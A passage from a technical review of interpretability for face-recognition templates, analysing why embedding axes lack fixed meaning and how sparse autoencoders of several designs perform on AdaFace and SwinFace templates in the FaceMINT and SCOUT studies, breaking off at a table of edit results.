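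Parde and colleagues then applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds perpendicular directions in template space and orders them by how much the templates vary along them. Identity was concentrated in roughly the first 150 components, gender mostly between 150 and 200, and viewpoint beyond 200. But each single unit's axis was about equally similar to components of all three kinds. A second network with a different architecture gave the same results.

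We can also use the figures from Parde and colleagues to test whether the axes point in random directions relative to gender. If the directions are random and all units have similar variance, the best of the 512 units should explain about ten times as much of the gender difference as the average unit, and about 70% of the units should pass their significance test. In the experiment, the best unit explained nine times as much as the average (4.1% against 0.45%) and 71.5% of the units passed, so this template's axes look randomly oriented relative to gender.

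### Active for half of all faces

Rot and colleagues counted how many Glint360K photographs activate each number in the AdaFace and SwinFace templates. Each number was active for about half of the photographs, with very little variation between numbers. The same was true of each principal component.

This resembles the DeepID2+ result, but "active" means something different in that network. In DeepID2+, an inactive unit outputs zero or close to it, as expected from a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative values with zero. The AdaFace and SwinFace coordinates can be positive or negative, and a value of −2 is as informative as a value of 2. If a coordinate's values are spread evenly around zero, it will be positive for half of all photographs whatever it encodes. In a gender-balanced dataset, for example, a coordinate that recorded only gender would be positive for half of the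 photographs, as would a coordinate with no meaning. PCA centres the data first, which has the same effect. The count therefore shows that the coordinates are not sparse, but not whether they are interpretable.

Rot and colleagues also state that none of the template's own 512 axes is interpretable by default. They base this on a general argument that architecture, training objective and optimizer encourage superposition, not on inspecting each axis. Parde and colleagues' measurements are better evidence, although they come from a different encoder.

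Part of the disagreement with the older work is a matter of definition, because a unit can predict an attribute well without representing only that attribute. But the best units in DeepID2+ are also far more selective than any template unit that Parde and colleagues measured. If values are normally distributed, a unit for which gender explains 4.1% of the variance can classify gender with only about 58% accuracy. For a unit to reach 97% on an attribute that half of the faces have, the attribute would have to explain nearly 80% of the unit's variance.

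### Why template axes need not mean anything

As mentioned earlier, rotating all templates together changes no match decision. To prove this, let $Q$ be a rotation of the 512-dimensional space, which means that $Q^\top Q$ is the identity matrix. If every template $x$ becomes $Qx$, then

$$(Qx)\cdot(Qy)=x^\top Q^\top Q\,y=x\cdot y$$

Setting $y=x$ shows that lengths do not change either, so every cosine similarity stays the same. The FMR and FNMR at every threshold also stay the same.

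Rotating the templates and the person centres together also leaves the ArcFace and CosFace losses unchanged. AdaFace also uses the template's length, which Kim and colleagues compare with the mean and standard deviation of the lengths in the training batch. Rotation changes none of these quantities, so the AdaFace loss stays the same too.

The network can also produce the rotated templates. If its last step is a linear layer $z=Wh+b$, where $h$ holds the values from the layer before, then replacing $W$ with $QW$ and $b$ with $Qb$ changes the output to $Qz$. The new encoder has the same design and makes the same decisions, but its 512 coordinates are different.

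Suppose a template has only two numbers. The first is 1 for old faces and −1 for young ones, and the second is 1 for faces with a beard and −1 for those without. In a dataset image search, the photographs that most activate the first coordinate show old people, some with beards and some without. Rotating the templates by 45 degrees turns the first coordinate into (age − beard)/√2. Old faces without beards now score 1.41, old faces with beards score 0 and young faces with beards score −1.41. The top results show only old people without beards, and a researcher might well report a feature for them. But the encoder works as before, and the apparent feature results from the choice of axes.

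Such tidy lists occur in practice. Diniz and Schwartz cite work by Szegedy and others in which people found meaning in network patterns even after switching to random axes. A ranking for a template coordinate is therefore informative only when compared with rankings for random directions.

PCA avoids this problem because its directions come from the data. If the templates rotate, the principal components rotate with them and still pick out the same differences between faces. A component may still lack a simple meaning, but it does not depend on an arbitrary choice of axes.

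### Does anything in the network fix the axes?

If all rotations of a template's axes are equally good, plain gradient descent does not favour any of them. *Parameter Symmetry Potentially Unifies Deep Learning Theory* (2025) describes a different case, deep linear networks, where training favours one of infinitely many solutions that compute the same function. With a template, if the last layer and the person centres start out rotated by $Q$, every later step is also rotated by $Q$, and so is the finished encoder. Starting weights drawn from the same normal distribution are equally likely in every rotation, so every final orientation is equally likely too. Optimizers such as Adam, which scale the step for each weight separately, do not have this symmetry.

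Many face encoders, including common versions of the ResNet design, apply batch normalization after the linear layer. This step subtracts each coordinate's mean and divides by its standard deviation, both measured on the training batch. Some implementations then multiply each coordinate by a learned scale and add a learned shift. A network with both can still produce any rotated version of its templates after training, because the scale can restore whatever variance the rotation requires.

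Normalizing each coordinate to a fixed scale breaks the rotational symmetry. Suppose two coordinates each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.5. Rotating them by 45 degrees would give variances of 1.5 and 0.5, which the normalization does not allow. AdaFace seems to use a fixed scale. If 512 coordinates each have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, a typical template should have a length of about √512 ≈ 22.6. Rot and colleagues report lengths for four sets of AdaFace templates, with averages between 19 and 25.

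But batch normalization's equal-variance requirement is a weak restriction and unrelated to meaning. A rotation in 512 dimensions has 130,816 free angles, and equal variances impose only 511 conditions on them. Principal components usually have unequal variances, so the requirement also favours coordinates that mix several components over coordinates that align with one. Batch normalization also centres the values, which explains why each coordinate is positive for about half of all faces.

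A nonlinearity has a stronger effect on the layer where it acts. ReLU treats each unit separately, so rotating the values before applying it gives a different result from rotating them afterwards. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (Bird, 2025) tested whether this draws representations towards particular axes. Bird trained small autoencoders on images of digits and everyday objects, using activation functions that act along directions other than the unit axes. The learned representations clustered around those directions instead of the unit axes. The networks were much smaller than those used for face recognition, but the experiment isolates the activation function as a cause.

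In a face encoder, this mechanism can give meaning to the units of the inner layers. It does not give meaning to the individual dimensions of the template, because the last linear layer can apply any rotation to its input, and the only steps after it are the normalization and a loss that rotation does not change.

The final nonlinearity probably explains much of the difference between the studies. The DeepID2+ units appear to be ReLU outputs, and a rotation would create negative values that such a layer cannot produce. The most predictive units that Diniz and Schwartz found were mostly in the middle of a ResNet, where ReLU also acts on the units. The training loss is an unlikely explanation, since DeepID2+ was trained to classify people and to control the distances between their representations, and rotation affects neither. But the networks also differ in depth and training data, and none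 of these studies changed the final nonlinearity alone.

### Maximizing a template coordinate

An image synthesized for coordinate 217 shows a change in the face that moves the template along that axis. But a second encoder that makes identical decisions could have a different coordinate 217 and produce a different image, so the 512 images are not an inventory of what the encoder represents. If the axes are random, even the axis closest to the gender direction is typically about 82 degrees away from it, and an image that maximizes that coordinate will mostly show things other than gender. Parde and colleagues likewise warn that pictures of top-layer units may be misleading. Maximizing units in inner layers is easier to justify, because the nonlinearity there gives the axes a special role.

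Researchers can train a network to have readable coordinates. In *Towards Interpretable Face Recognition*, Yin, Tran and colleagues (2018) added two terms to the loss. One pushes the filters behind different coordinates to respond to different parts of the face. The other penalizes changes in most of the coordinates when a patch of the photograph is covered, so that each patch affects only a few. Rotating the coordinates would mix the filters and spoil both properties, so this training favours particular axes. Recognition accuracy stayed about the same or improved. However, the added terms mainly control which part of the face a coordinate depends on, not which feature within that part.

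For an encoder that is already trained, the alternative is to maximize $d\cdot x$ for a better direction $d$ instead of maximizing a single coordinate. The direction can come from PCA, labelled attributes or a sparse autoencoder. Rot and colleagues judged by eye that images synthesized for sparse autoencoder directions were much more coherent than those for individual template units.

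## Sparse autoencoders on face templates: how they are built and what sparsity costs

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds directions in template space without attribute labels. It is a small network with two layers, which researchers train on templates from a finished face encoder. The first layer turns a template into a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero. The second layer rebuilds the template from this list. If each non-zero number stands for something a person can recognize, such as thick glasses, the list is easier to read than the template. Both the method and most of the evidence about its faults come from research on language models.

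### Code, dictionary and loss

In the standard design, which Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, take as their baseline, the first layer computes a code with one number for each sparse feature:

$$f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b_{\text{dec}})+b_{\text{enc}}\bigr)$$

Because of the ReLU, a feature is either inactive or has a positive strength. The subscript "enc" is there because papers on SAEs also call this layer an encoder, but it is separate from the face encoder. The second layer, the decoder, adds up the dictionary vectors $d_i$ of the active features, each multiplied by its strength:

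$$\hat x=b_{\text{dec}}+\sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$$

The vector $b_{\text{dec}}$ is a fixed starting point, roughly the average template. The number of active features for a given face is its L0.

In the two-number template from the discussion of superposition, for example, the three arrows for glasses, beard and hat can serve as both the dictionary vectors and the rows of $W_{\text{enc}}$, with both $b$ vectors set to zero. A face with only glasses, at (1, 0), has projections of 1, −0.5 and −0.5 onto the arrows. ReLU turns these into the code (1, 0, 0), and the decoder returns (1, 0) exactly. A face with glasses and a beard produces the code (0.5, 0.5, 0). The right two features are active, but at half their strength because their arrows partly oppose each other, so the rebuilt template is half as long as it should be. In 512 dimensions the dictionary vectors can be almost perpendicular, so they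 interfere much less.

Training minimizes the loss

$$L(x)=\|x-\hat x\|^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i(x)$$

The first term is the reconstruction error and the second is the L1 penalty. Raising $\lambda$ shrinks the code but increases the reconstruction error. The penalty uses L1 because L0, the more direct choice, has a gradient that is zero or undefined. L0 jumps when a feature switches on and is flat everywhere else.

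### Shrinkage, a loophole and dead features

The L1 penalty reduces the strength of every active feature, including those that belong in the code. This effect is called shrinkage. Suppose a template lies exactly one unit along a dictionary vector of length one, and $\lambda$ is 1. The loss for a code value $f$ is then $(1-f)^2+f$, which is smallest at $f=1/2$, so the SAE rebuilds only half of a template it could have rebuilt perfectly. In general, the code value falls short by $\lambda/2$.

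Training can also lower the penalty without making the code sparser. Halving every code value and doubling every dictionary vector halves the penalty but leaves the reconstruction and the set of active features unchanged. To prevent this, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues keep the dictionary vectors at length one during training.

A third problem is that features can die. If the input to a feature's ReLU is negative for every template, the feature always outputs zero and its weights receive no gradient, so it cannot recover. An SAE with tens of thousands of features may therefore use only a fraction of them. One remedy, called resampling, periodically gives dead features new starting weights.

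### Gated, TopK, JumpReLU and BatchTopK

A code value determines both whether a feature is active and how strongly. Only the first of these needs a penalty, so the **gated SAE** of Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues computes them separately:

$$f(x)=\mathbb{1}\bigl[\pi_{\text{gate}}(x)>0\bigr]\odot\mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(W_{\text{mag}}(x-b_{\text{dec}})+b_{\text{mag}}\bigr)$$

$$\pi_{\text{gate}}(x)=W_{\text{gate}}(x-b_{\text{dec}})+b_{\text{gate}}$$

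The first factor is 1 or 0 for each feature, the second is its strength, and $\odot$ multiplies them entry by entry. The two matrices share their rows up to a positive scale factor for each feature, which saves parameters. Since a switch between 0 and 1 has no useful gradient, the loss penalizes the positive part of the gate's input instead, and a third term trains the gate to detect features that help reconstruction:

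$$L=\|x-\hat x\|^2+\lambda\,\|\mathrm{ReLU}(\pi_{\text{gate}})\|_1+\|x-\hat x_{\text{frozen}}(\mathrm{ReLU}(\pi_{\text{gate}}))\|^2$$

"Frozen" means the third term cannot change the decoder. The penalty now shrinks only the gate's values, which never reach the final reconstruction. On language models, gated SAEs needed about half as many active features as the standard design to reach similar reconstruction quality, though each training step took 50% more computation.

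The **TopK SAE** of Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, has no sparsity penalty and therefore no shrinkage. It keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero:

$$f(x)=\mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}x+b_{\text{enc}})$$

Features that never reach the top $k$ receive no gradient, so TopK needs its own remedy for dead features, an auxiliary loss given in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025). Let $e=x-\hat x$ be the part of the template that the active features missed. The decoder makes a second reconstruction, $\hat e$, from only the strongest dead features, and the loss adds a small multiple of $\|e-\hat e\|^2$. This trains dead features to represent what the active ones missed. Gao and colleagues report that it eliminates almost all dead features by the end of training.

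The **JumpReLU SAE** of Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, gives each feature a learned positive threshold $\theta$:

$$\mathrm{JumpReLU}_\theta(z)=z\,H(z-\theta)$$

Here $H$ is 1 for positive numbers and 0 for negative ones. Suppose the input to a beard feature is about 1 for bearded faces and up to 0.2 for everyone else. ReLU keeps the small positive values, which are false alarms. Lowering the feature's bias by 0.2 removes them but also reduces the correct values to about 0.8, while a threshold just above 0.2 removes them and leaves the correct values at about 1.

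The loss penalizes L0 directly, as $\|x-\hat x\|^2+\lambda\|f(x)\|_0$. For a single template, this loss is constant in $\theta$ except at sudden jumps, but the average over many templates changes smoothly, because raising $\theta$ slightly switches the feature off only for the few templates just above the threshold. The training procedure estimates how much these borderline activations help the reconstruction and compares that with the penalty $\lambda$ for each one. On the language model Gemma 2 9B, JumpReLU reconstructed activations better than gated SAEs at the same L0, and at least as well as TopK.

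FaceMINT's literature review describes JumpReLU as a learnable branch that sends negative inputs through a low-rank transformation. The original JumpReLU has no such branch, and a later passage in FaceMINT describes JumpReLU correctly.

TopK gives a plain frontal portrait as many active features as a face with a hat, sunglasses and a microphone. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) introduced **BatchTopK**, which fixes only the average number of active features per template. It keeps the $B\times k$ largest values in a batch of $B$ templates, regardless of which templates they come from. A single template has no batch, so after training Todorov and colleagues replace this selection with one learned threshold $\tau$ shared by all features, which amounts to a JumpReLU. Dead features can still occur. On synthetic data, *SynthSAEBench*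 (2026) found more of them in BatchTopK SAEs at an average L0 of 15, despite the auxiliary loss, though those features did activate very rarely.

### FaceMINT's grid search

Rot and colleagues trained four types of SAE on AdaFace and SwinFace templates from Glint360K. Each SAE has 65,536 features, or 128 for every number in the template. They varied $\lambda$ from $10^{-12}$ to $10^{-2}$ by factors of ten, and $k$ from 50 to 10,000. Each run took about two hours on one graphics card. They chose the following runs as the best, "focusing on near-perfect reconstruction". A feature counts as alive if it was active at least once during training.

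| SAE type | SwinFace: L0 | SwinFace: alive | AdaFace: L0 | AdaFace: alive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 206 | 64% | 445 | 95% |
| Gated | 301 | 78% | 342 | 96% |
| TopK | 200 | 94% | 400 | 99% |
| JumpReLU | 245 | 15% | 941 | 67% |

The largest reconstruction error among these eight runs is 0.0026. The grid also shows what such errors mean. When the penalty is so strong that every code value is zero, the decoder returns the same vector for every face, and the error is about 0.91. Dividing an error by 0.91 therefore gives the share of the variation among templates that an SAE fails to reproduce. The TopK runs show how this share depends on the number of active features:

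| Active features ($k$) | AdaFace: unexplained | SwinFace: unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 24% | 19% |
| 100 | 16% | 7% |
| 200 | 11% | under 0.01% |
| 300 | 3% | under 0.01% |
| 400 | 0.03% | under 0.01% |

According to a figure caption in FaceMINT, most of the SAEs need about 100 directions. The grid search does not support this, since 100 active features leave 16% of the variation unexplained for AdaFace and 7% for SwinFace.

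The ranking of SAE types from language models doesn't hold here either. For SwinFace, the gated SAE uses more active features than the plain L1 version at nearly the same error. JumpReLU's 941 active features for AdaFace partly reflect which run was selected, because another run in the grid, with $\lambda=10^{-9}$, used 660 and had a slightly lower error. The settings are a factor of ten apart and each was run only once, so small differences between the types mean little.

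The L1 results also suggest that FaceMINT left the scaling loophole open. At $\lambda=10^{-3}$, the code values for an AdaFace template add up to 9.1 on average, and the reconstruction is almost exact. A typical template lies about $\sqrt{512\times0.91}\approx 21.6$ from the decoder's starting point. Dictionary vectors of length 1, with weights that add up to 9.1, can reach at most 9.1 from that point, so the actual vectors must be longer than 2 on average. This would explain why raising $\lambda$ from $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-3}$ reduced the sum of the code values from 56 to 9 but L0 only from 597 to 406.

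### How much 400 active features save

An L0 of 400 should be compared with 512, the length of the template, rather than with the dictionary size of 65,536. Any 512 linearly independent directions can rebuild any list of 512 numbers exactly. Because code values cannot be negative, an SAE would also need the opposite of each direction, which makes a dictionary of 1,024 vectors. This dictionary needs no training, gives zero error and never uses more than 512 features for a face. The AdaFace TopK SAE uses about a fifth fewer active features than that maximum, while the JumpReLU SAE uses more, at 941. Rot and colleagues conclude that SAEs "effectively reduce dimensionality", but these figures do not support that conclusion for AdaFace.

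The gated SAE may work much like that untrained dictionary. Rot and colleagues found that its features fall into two groups. A small, dense group behaves like the template's own coordinates, each of which is active for about half of all photographs. Features in the other group are each active for only 10 to 100 of the 17 million photographs on average. Even 65,000 features, each active for 100 photographs, would add up to only about 0.4 active features per photograph. Nearly all of the roughly 300 active features must therefore come from the dense group, which would need about 600 members if each is active half the time.

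The number of active features also barely changes from face to face. In the photographs Rot and colleagues used for their editing tests, the gated SwinFace SAE averaged 302 active features with a standard deviation of 2, and the AdaFace JumpReLU SAE averaged 942 with a standard deviation of about 1. If several hundred features switched on and off independently, the count would usually vary by a dozen or more. Counts this steady suggest that most active features are either always on or paired with an opposite, so that exactly one of each pair is active. The samples were small (16 to 62 photographs per edit), but the counts are consistent with the histograms. These SAEs seem to rebuild templates mainly from dense coordinates, with rare features contributing to particular faces.

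PCA would be the natural comparison. For any fixed number of directions shared by all faces, PCA gives the lowest possible squared error. An SAE can choose different directions for each face, so it should need fewer active features than PCA needs components to reach the same error. FaceMINT uses PCA only in its histograms and reports no PCA reconstruction with 200 or 400 components, so we can't tell how much choosing directions for each face reduces the error.

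For SwinFace, the gain may be close to zero. In the run with $k=100$, only 0.44% of the dictionary (about 290 features) was alive, yet the SAE reproduced 93% of the variation. Its reconstructions span at most 290 dimensions, so PCA with 290 components would do at least as well. The L1 SAE also stays at 205 or 206 active features when $\lambda$ rises tenfold, with almost no error. Both results would make sense if SwinFace templates varied in only about 200 dimensions, in which case using 200 active features would save nothing.

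Individual features can still be useful. For example, a feature that is active for one photograph in ten thousand can mark infants, whichever other features are active. But reading a whole face from its code looks less feasible, because a list of 400 active features, most of them dense, is hardly easier for a person to read than 512 numbers.

### SCOUT's smaller dictionary

Todorov and colleagues made the opposite choice, using BatchTopK SAEs with 8,192 features, of which an average of 32 are active. Training takes about 20 minutes per encoder, and every feature is active at least once on Glint360K. However, their choice makes the reconstructions much less faithful. The average cosine similarity between a template and its reconstruction is 0.77 for ADA-iR50 and ARC-iR100, 0.81 for ADA-ViT and 0.83 for SWIN-T.

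To see what a cosine of 0.7743, the exact figure for ADA-iR50, means, take a template of length one. The best approximation along the reconstruction's direction has length 0.7743, and the missing part is perpendicular to it. By Pythagoras, the squared length of the missing part is

$$1-0.7743^2\approx 0.40$$

so the SAE loses about 40% of the template's squared length. Dividing by 512 gives 0.00078, which matches the error of 0.0008 that Todorov and colleagues report. The same calculation reproduces their figures for the other three encoders, where the loss ranges from 31% to 41%.

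The division by 512 matters because the same table lists a similar-looking error, 0.0003, for FaceMINT's AdaFace SAE. But FaceMINT's templates are not scaled to length one, and 0.0003 is only 0.03% of their variation. The real gap between the two SAEs is more than a thousandfold. Todorov and colleagues acknowledge that their reconstructions are less faithful, and they report the cosines, 0.7743 against 0.9998, which show the difference clearly.

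SCOUT's reconstructions lie 34 to 40 degrees from the original templates. That is further than a photograph's template lay from its person's mean in the ArcFace tests, which was 28 degrees on average. A reconstruction would still match its original, since Rot and colleagues put AdaFace's match threshold at a cosine of about 0.25, but it might not match another photograph of the same person.

For language models, researchers test this by putting the reconstruction back into the model and measuring how much worse its predictions become. The equivalent for faces would be the FNMR of reconstructed templates at a fixed FMR, which neither FaceMINT nor SCOUT reports.

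Even an untrained dictionary would achieve part of SCOUT's cosine. If templates were spread evenly over all directions and the dictionary consisted of 8,192 random directions, keeping the 32 largest projections and weighting each direction by its projection would give a cosine of about 0.6, which corresponds to 36% of the squared length. The trained SAEs capture 59% to 69% of the squared length, so they have learned real structure, but less than the raw cosines suggest.

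Face templates also seem harder to compress in this way than embeddings of text. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) trained TopK SAEs on embeddings of astronomy and computer science papers. Its fitted curves imply that an SAE with 8,192 features, 32 of them active for each embedding, would leave about 15% of the variation unexplained. Face templates may be harder to compress because training for recognition spreads the differences between people over many directions, as it did in the network that Parde and colleagues studied.

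Todorov and colleagues accept the loss because they use the SAE as a dictionary to search, not as a replacement for the template. They edit a template by adding a dictionary vector to the original, which preserves the part that the SAE cannot reproduce. It is unclear what the missing 31% to 41% contains. A search for attributes loses little if it is mostly details that distinguish individuals, but the search will miss any whole attributes it includes.

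The team also cites the low average similarity between dictionary vectors, 0.045 to 0.058, as a sign that the features are not redundant, but this is weak evidence. If every feature had an exact duplicate, only 4,096 of the roughly 33.5 million pairs of vectors would be identical, and the average would rise by about 0.0001. The similarity of each vector to its nearest neighbour would be more informative.

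### Does a second training run find the same features?

Training an SAE starts from random weights, and the loss has many local minima, so two runs can learn different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same language model activations in the same order, changing only the random seed. They matched features one to one and counted a pair as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 for both the encoding weights and the dictionary vectors. On Pythia 160M, a small language model, two TopK SAEs with 32,768 features each shared 42% of them. On the much larger Llama 3 8B, with 131,072 features per SAE, the share was 30%. Even with nine seeds on Pythia, about 35% of an SAE's features appeared in no other run. Many of the unshared features had good explanations, so a clear interpretation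 does not show that a feature would appear in another run.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) are less pessimistic in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features and 64 active, and calculated how often each feature reappeared in the other runs. They compared only dictionary vectors, again with a cosine threshold of 0.7. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the runs. About 52% of features were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of runs, and 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. The stable features contributed most to reconstruction. Masking them affected it much more than masking even four times as many unstable features.

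Together, the unstable features covered nearly the same subspace in every run, although their individual directions changed, so they were not simply noise. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data in which 20 of 100 true features shared a plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly, but features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Something similar could happen with faces if, for instance, hair colour varied continuously within a plane of template space. One run might then produce a feature for dark hair and another a feature for light brown hair, and neither would be wrong.

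Both teams found L1 SAEs more stable than TopK SAEs. In the GPT-2 experiments, 81% of the features in an L1 SAE with about 62 active features were stable and almost none were unstable, but the SAE explained 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for TopK. Both teams also found that TopK features become less reproducible as $k$ grows, and Paulo and Belrose found that reproducibility also falls as the dictionary grows. If this holds for face templates, FaceMINT's TopK SAEs, with 65,536 features and $k$ of 200 or 400, should be less reproducible than SCOUT's.

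Neither FaceMINT nor SCOUT reports a repeated run with a different seed. Todorov and colleagues call their feature directions stable, but their evidence comes from a single SAE per encoder. Outside language research, *PhysSAE* (2026) includes such a check on networks that solve physics equations. It trained three SAEs for each network and discusses a low average cosine, about 0.35, between matched features. The test would be quick for faces, since ten of SCOUT's training runs would take less than four hours. It would also be easy to interpret. Among 8,192 random directions in 512 dimensions, the closest to a given vector typically has a cosine of only about 0.17, so a match above 0.7 would be very unlikely to occur by chance.

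A second control is to train an SAE on an untrained network. When Gerasimov and colleagues did this with a randomly initialized GPT-2, few features were stable, but automatic explanations of the features could still score highly. For faces, the SAE would be trained on templates from an encoder with random weights. Photographs of people in hats would probably still produce somewhat similar templates, because their pixels are similar. Without this control, it is hard to tell how much of a "baseball cap" feature comes from what the encoder learned.

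### Does a larger dictionary find the same features?

The size of the dictionary also affects what its features represent. Leask and colleagues compared eight SAEs with 768 to 98,304 features, trained on one layer of GPT-2. They inserted single features from a larger SAE into a smaller one and measured the reconstruction error. Some features reduced the error, so they carried information that the smaller SAE had missed, while others increased it because they duplicated something the smaller SAE already represented.

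Many of the duplicates were more specific than the originals. One cause is the pressure for sparsity. Suppose inputs have one of three colours and one of three shapes. A small dictionary can use six features, with each input activating two of them, such as "blue" and "square". A dictionary with nine features can give every combination its own entry, so a blue square activates only one. The second code is sparser but no longer separates colour from shape. To split such combined features, Leask and colleagues trained another SAE on the dictionary vectors of a large SAE. It split a feature for Einstein into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

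Some of the features that Rot and colleagues named, such as "bald white men" and "young male Asians", look like compounds of this kind. They could reflect how the encoder represents these people or result from the large dictionary. Training smaller SAEs on the same templates would help distinguish the two explanations, but FaceMINT uses only one dictionary size.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that SAEs can find real units. They prove that if a representation is built from a fixed set of sparse features, SAEs of increasing size, with suitable sparsity, should recover more of those features, starting with the most common. A broad feature that splits as the dictionary grows should eventually return alongside its parts. They tested this on two text embedding models, which, like face encoders, produce one vector per input. About 70% of the features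 in SAEs with 4,096 entries had a match in every larger SAE, up to 131,072 entries. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their features, whereas principal components mostly shared none. In some cases, a broad feature disappeared and then returned.

These results are encouraging for face templates, but the theory requires that each template have only one possible code. If two different codes with $k$ active features produced the same template, subtracting one from the other would give a combination of up to $2k$ dictionary vectors that sums to zero. Ruling this out requires every set of $2k$ dictionary vectors to be linearly independent, which is impossible in 512 dimensions once $k$ exceeds 256. The theory therefore doesn't cover the AdaFace SAEs that Rot and colleagues selected, which have 342 to 941 active features. SCOUT, with 32, is well within the limit.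 However, Peng and colleagues stress that $k$ must also suit the data, and nobody has established how many features a face template combines.

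## Finding, naming and testing features in FaceMINT

A trained SAE produces numbered features without names. Rot and colleagues named some of their SAE's features by looking at the photographs that activate them, then tested the names with a survey, synthesized images, edited photographs and automatic classifiers. The tests support several of the names well, but they don't show that an edit affects only one feature, or that a feature responds to most of the faces its name describes.

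### From 65,536 features to a shortlist

Rot and colleagues first sorted the features by density, the share of Glint360K photographs that activate them. The rarest features were activated by too few photographs to interpret, unless those photographs all showed one person. The team also examined features active for more than 10% of the dataset, and for the vast majority of these, even the photographs that activated them most strongly had nothing visible in common. The team therefore sampled 200 features per SAE from those activated by 170 to 17,000 photographs, or between one in 100,000 and one in 1,000.

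Features in this band are the easiest to interpret, but, like the rare features of the gated SAE, they make up only a small part of any one face's code. Even if each of the 65,536 features were active for one photograph in 1,000, a photograph would activate only about 66 of them on average, compared with the 941 active per face in the AdaFace JumpReLU SAE.

For each sampled feature, the team inspected up to 256 of the photographs that activated it most strongly. They rejected features that responded to a single person. Two examiners independently looked for a pattern shared by most of the photographs, and a feature counted as interpretable only if both gave it the same interpretation. The team also used DIP to synthesize an image for each feature. Ideally the image would show the same pattern, but a feature could keep its name without a matching image.

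As with single units, a name based on the top 256 photographs may not fit the rest, since those 256 can be as little as 1.5% of the photographs that activate the feature. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, searched an SAE trained on DINOv2, a general image model, for a feature that represents Brazil. One feature was active on the Brazilian pictures they tried, but the photographs that activated it most showed lamps. The FaceMINT examiners could be misled in the opposite way, because they saw the photographs that activated a feature most strongly but not the weaker ones.

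### Sixteen named features

The table lists the features that Rot and colleagues present, with results from the survey and their count of the people in each feature's top 256 photographs. A dash means no result is available.

| Feature | Encoder and SAE | Survey agreement | Synthesized image accepted | People in top 256 | Most photos of one person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infants | AdaFace, JumpReLU | 98% | 100% | 122 | 8 |
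| Caricatures, comics | AdaFace, JumpReLU | 99% | 100% | 132 | 16 |
| Older men, beards | AdaFace, JumpReLU | 98% | 87% | 65 | 77 |
| Young male Asians | AdaFace, JumpReLU | 96% | 88% | 50 | 47 |
| Bindi | AdaFace, JumpReLU | 89% | 47% | 41 | 92 |
| Overweight | AdaFace, JumpReLU | 60% | – | 87 | 31 |
| Baseball caps | AdaFace, JumpReLU | – | – | 108 | 61 |
| Bald white men | AdaFace, TopK | 98% | 70% | 246 | 3 |
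| Squinting | SwinFace, JumpReLU | 25% | 57% | 170 | 8 |
| Red cheeks | SwinFace, TopK | 19% | 67% | 230 | 6 |
| Mouth obstructed | SwinFace, gated | 96% | – | 234 | 4 |
| Large forehead | SwinFace, gated | 17% | – | 233 | 5 |
| Eyeglasses | SwinFace, gated | – | – | 128 | 26 |
| Dark hair, background | SwinFace, gated | – | – | 71 | 106 |
| Arab headdress | SwinFace, gated | – | – | 165 | 15 |
| Nasolabial folds | SwinFace, gated | – | – | 225 | 7 |

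If the team sampled 200 features from each of its eight SAEs, the examiners looked at 1,600, but FaceMINT doesn't report how many they could interpret or how often they disagreed. It reports only that relatively few features have readily apparent interpretations. Without the overall share of interpretable features, we can't tell whether the sixteen examples are typical of the band or the best of those examined.

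### Do other people see the same pattern?

Rot and colleagues recruited 89 people, nine of them experts in biometrics, through their research groups and social media. They showed the participants the top photographs and asked them to describe in their own words what the pictures had in common. The team then decided whether each answer matched its own name for the feature.

Seven of the eleven features with results reached at least 89% agreement. Three SwinFace features (squinting, red cheeks and large forehead) fell below 25%. The seven AdaFace features averaged 91% and the four SwinFace features 39%. For large forehead, only about 15 of the 89 people gave a matching answer, and others suggested a weird stare, a pointy nose or dark eyes. The team says agreement was above chance for every feature but gives no chance level, which is hard to define for free-text answers.

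The scoring was also lenient. The team accepted "Indian women" as a match for bindi, "baldness" for bald white men and "elliptical head shape" for large forehead. The difference in the first match is important, because a feature for Indian women and a feature for the mark on the forehead would respond differently to an Indian woman without a bindi. The high scores therefore show that the top photographs share an obvious theme, but not that the team named it correctly.

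### When optimization fails

The team could not synthesize a coherent image for about 20% of the randomly sampled AdaFace directions and about 75% of those from SwinFace, a difference that may come from the encoders' architectures. The team has images for six of the eight named AdaFace features and two of the eight named SwinFace features. Activation stayed much lower in failed runs than in successful ones, so a researcher can detect a failure without judging the image.

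Failure to synthesize an image is weak evidence that a feature's name is wrong. The baseball caps feature has no synthesized image, yet it switches off completely when the cap is edited out. A successful run doesn't guarantee a clear feature either, since squinting and red cheeks have images but did badly in the survey. Rot and colleagues report a correlation of 0.455 between survey agreement and having an image, and suggest that features people can identify are also easier to optimize. With only eleven features, the p-value is 0.16, so the correlation could easily be due to chance.

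Participants whose description matched the team's also judged whether the synthesized image showed the same concept. All of them agreed for infants and caricatures, but only 47% agreed for bindi. They had already seen the photographs, so asking new participants to name the synthesized image alone would be a harder test.

### Editing the feature out of a photograph

The edit study tests the names more directly. For five features, the team changed photographs to remove the named property and measured the feature again, using 62 pairs of photographs for bindi and 16 for each of the other four. The table shows the averages.

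| Edit | Activation | Active features (L0) | Cosine between the two templates |
|---|---|---|---|
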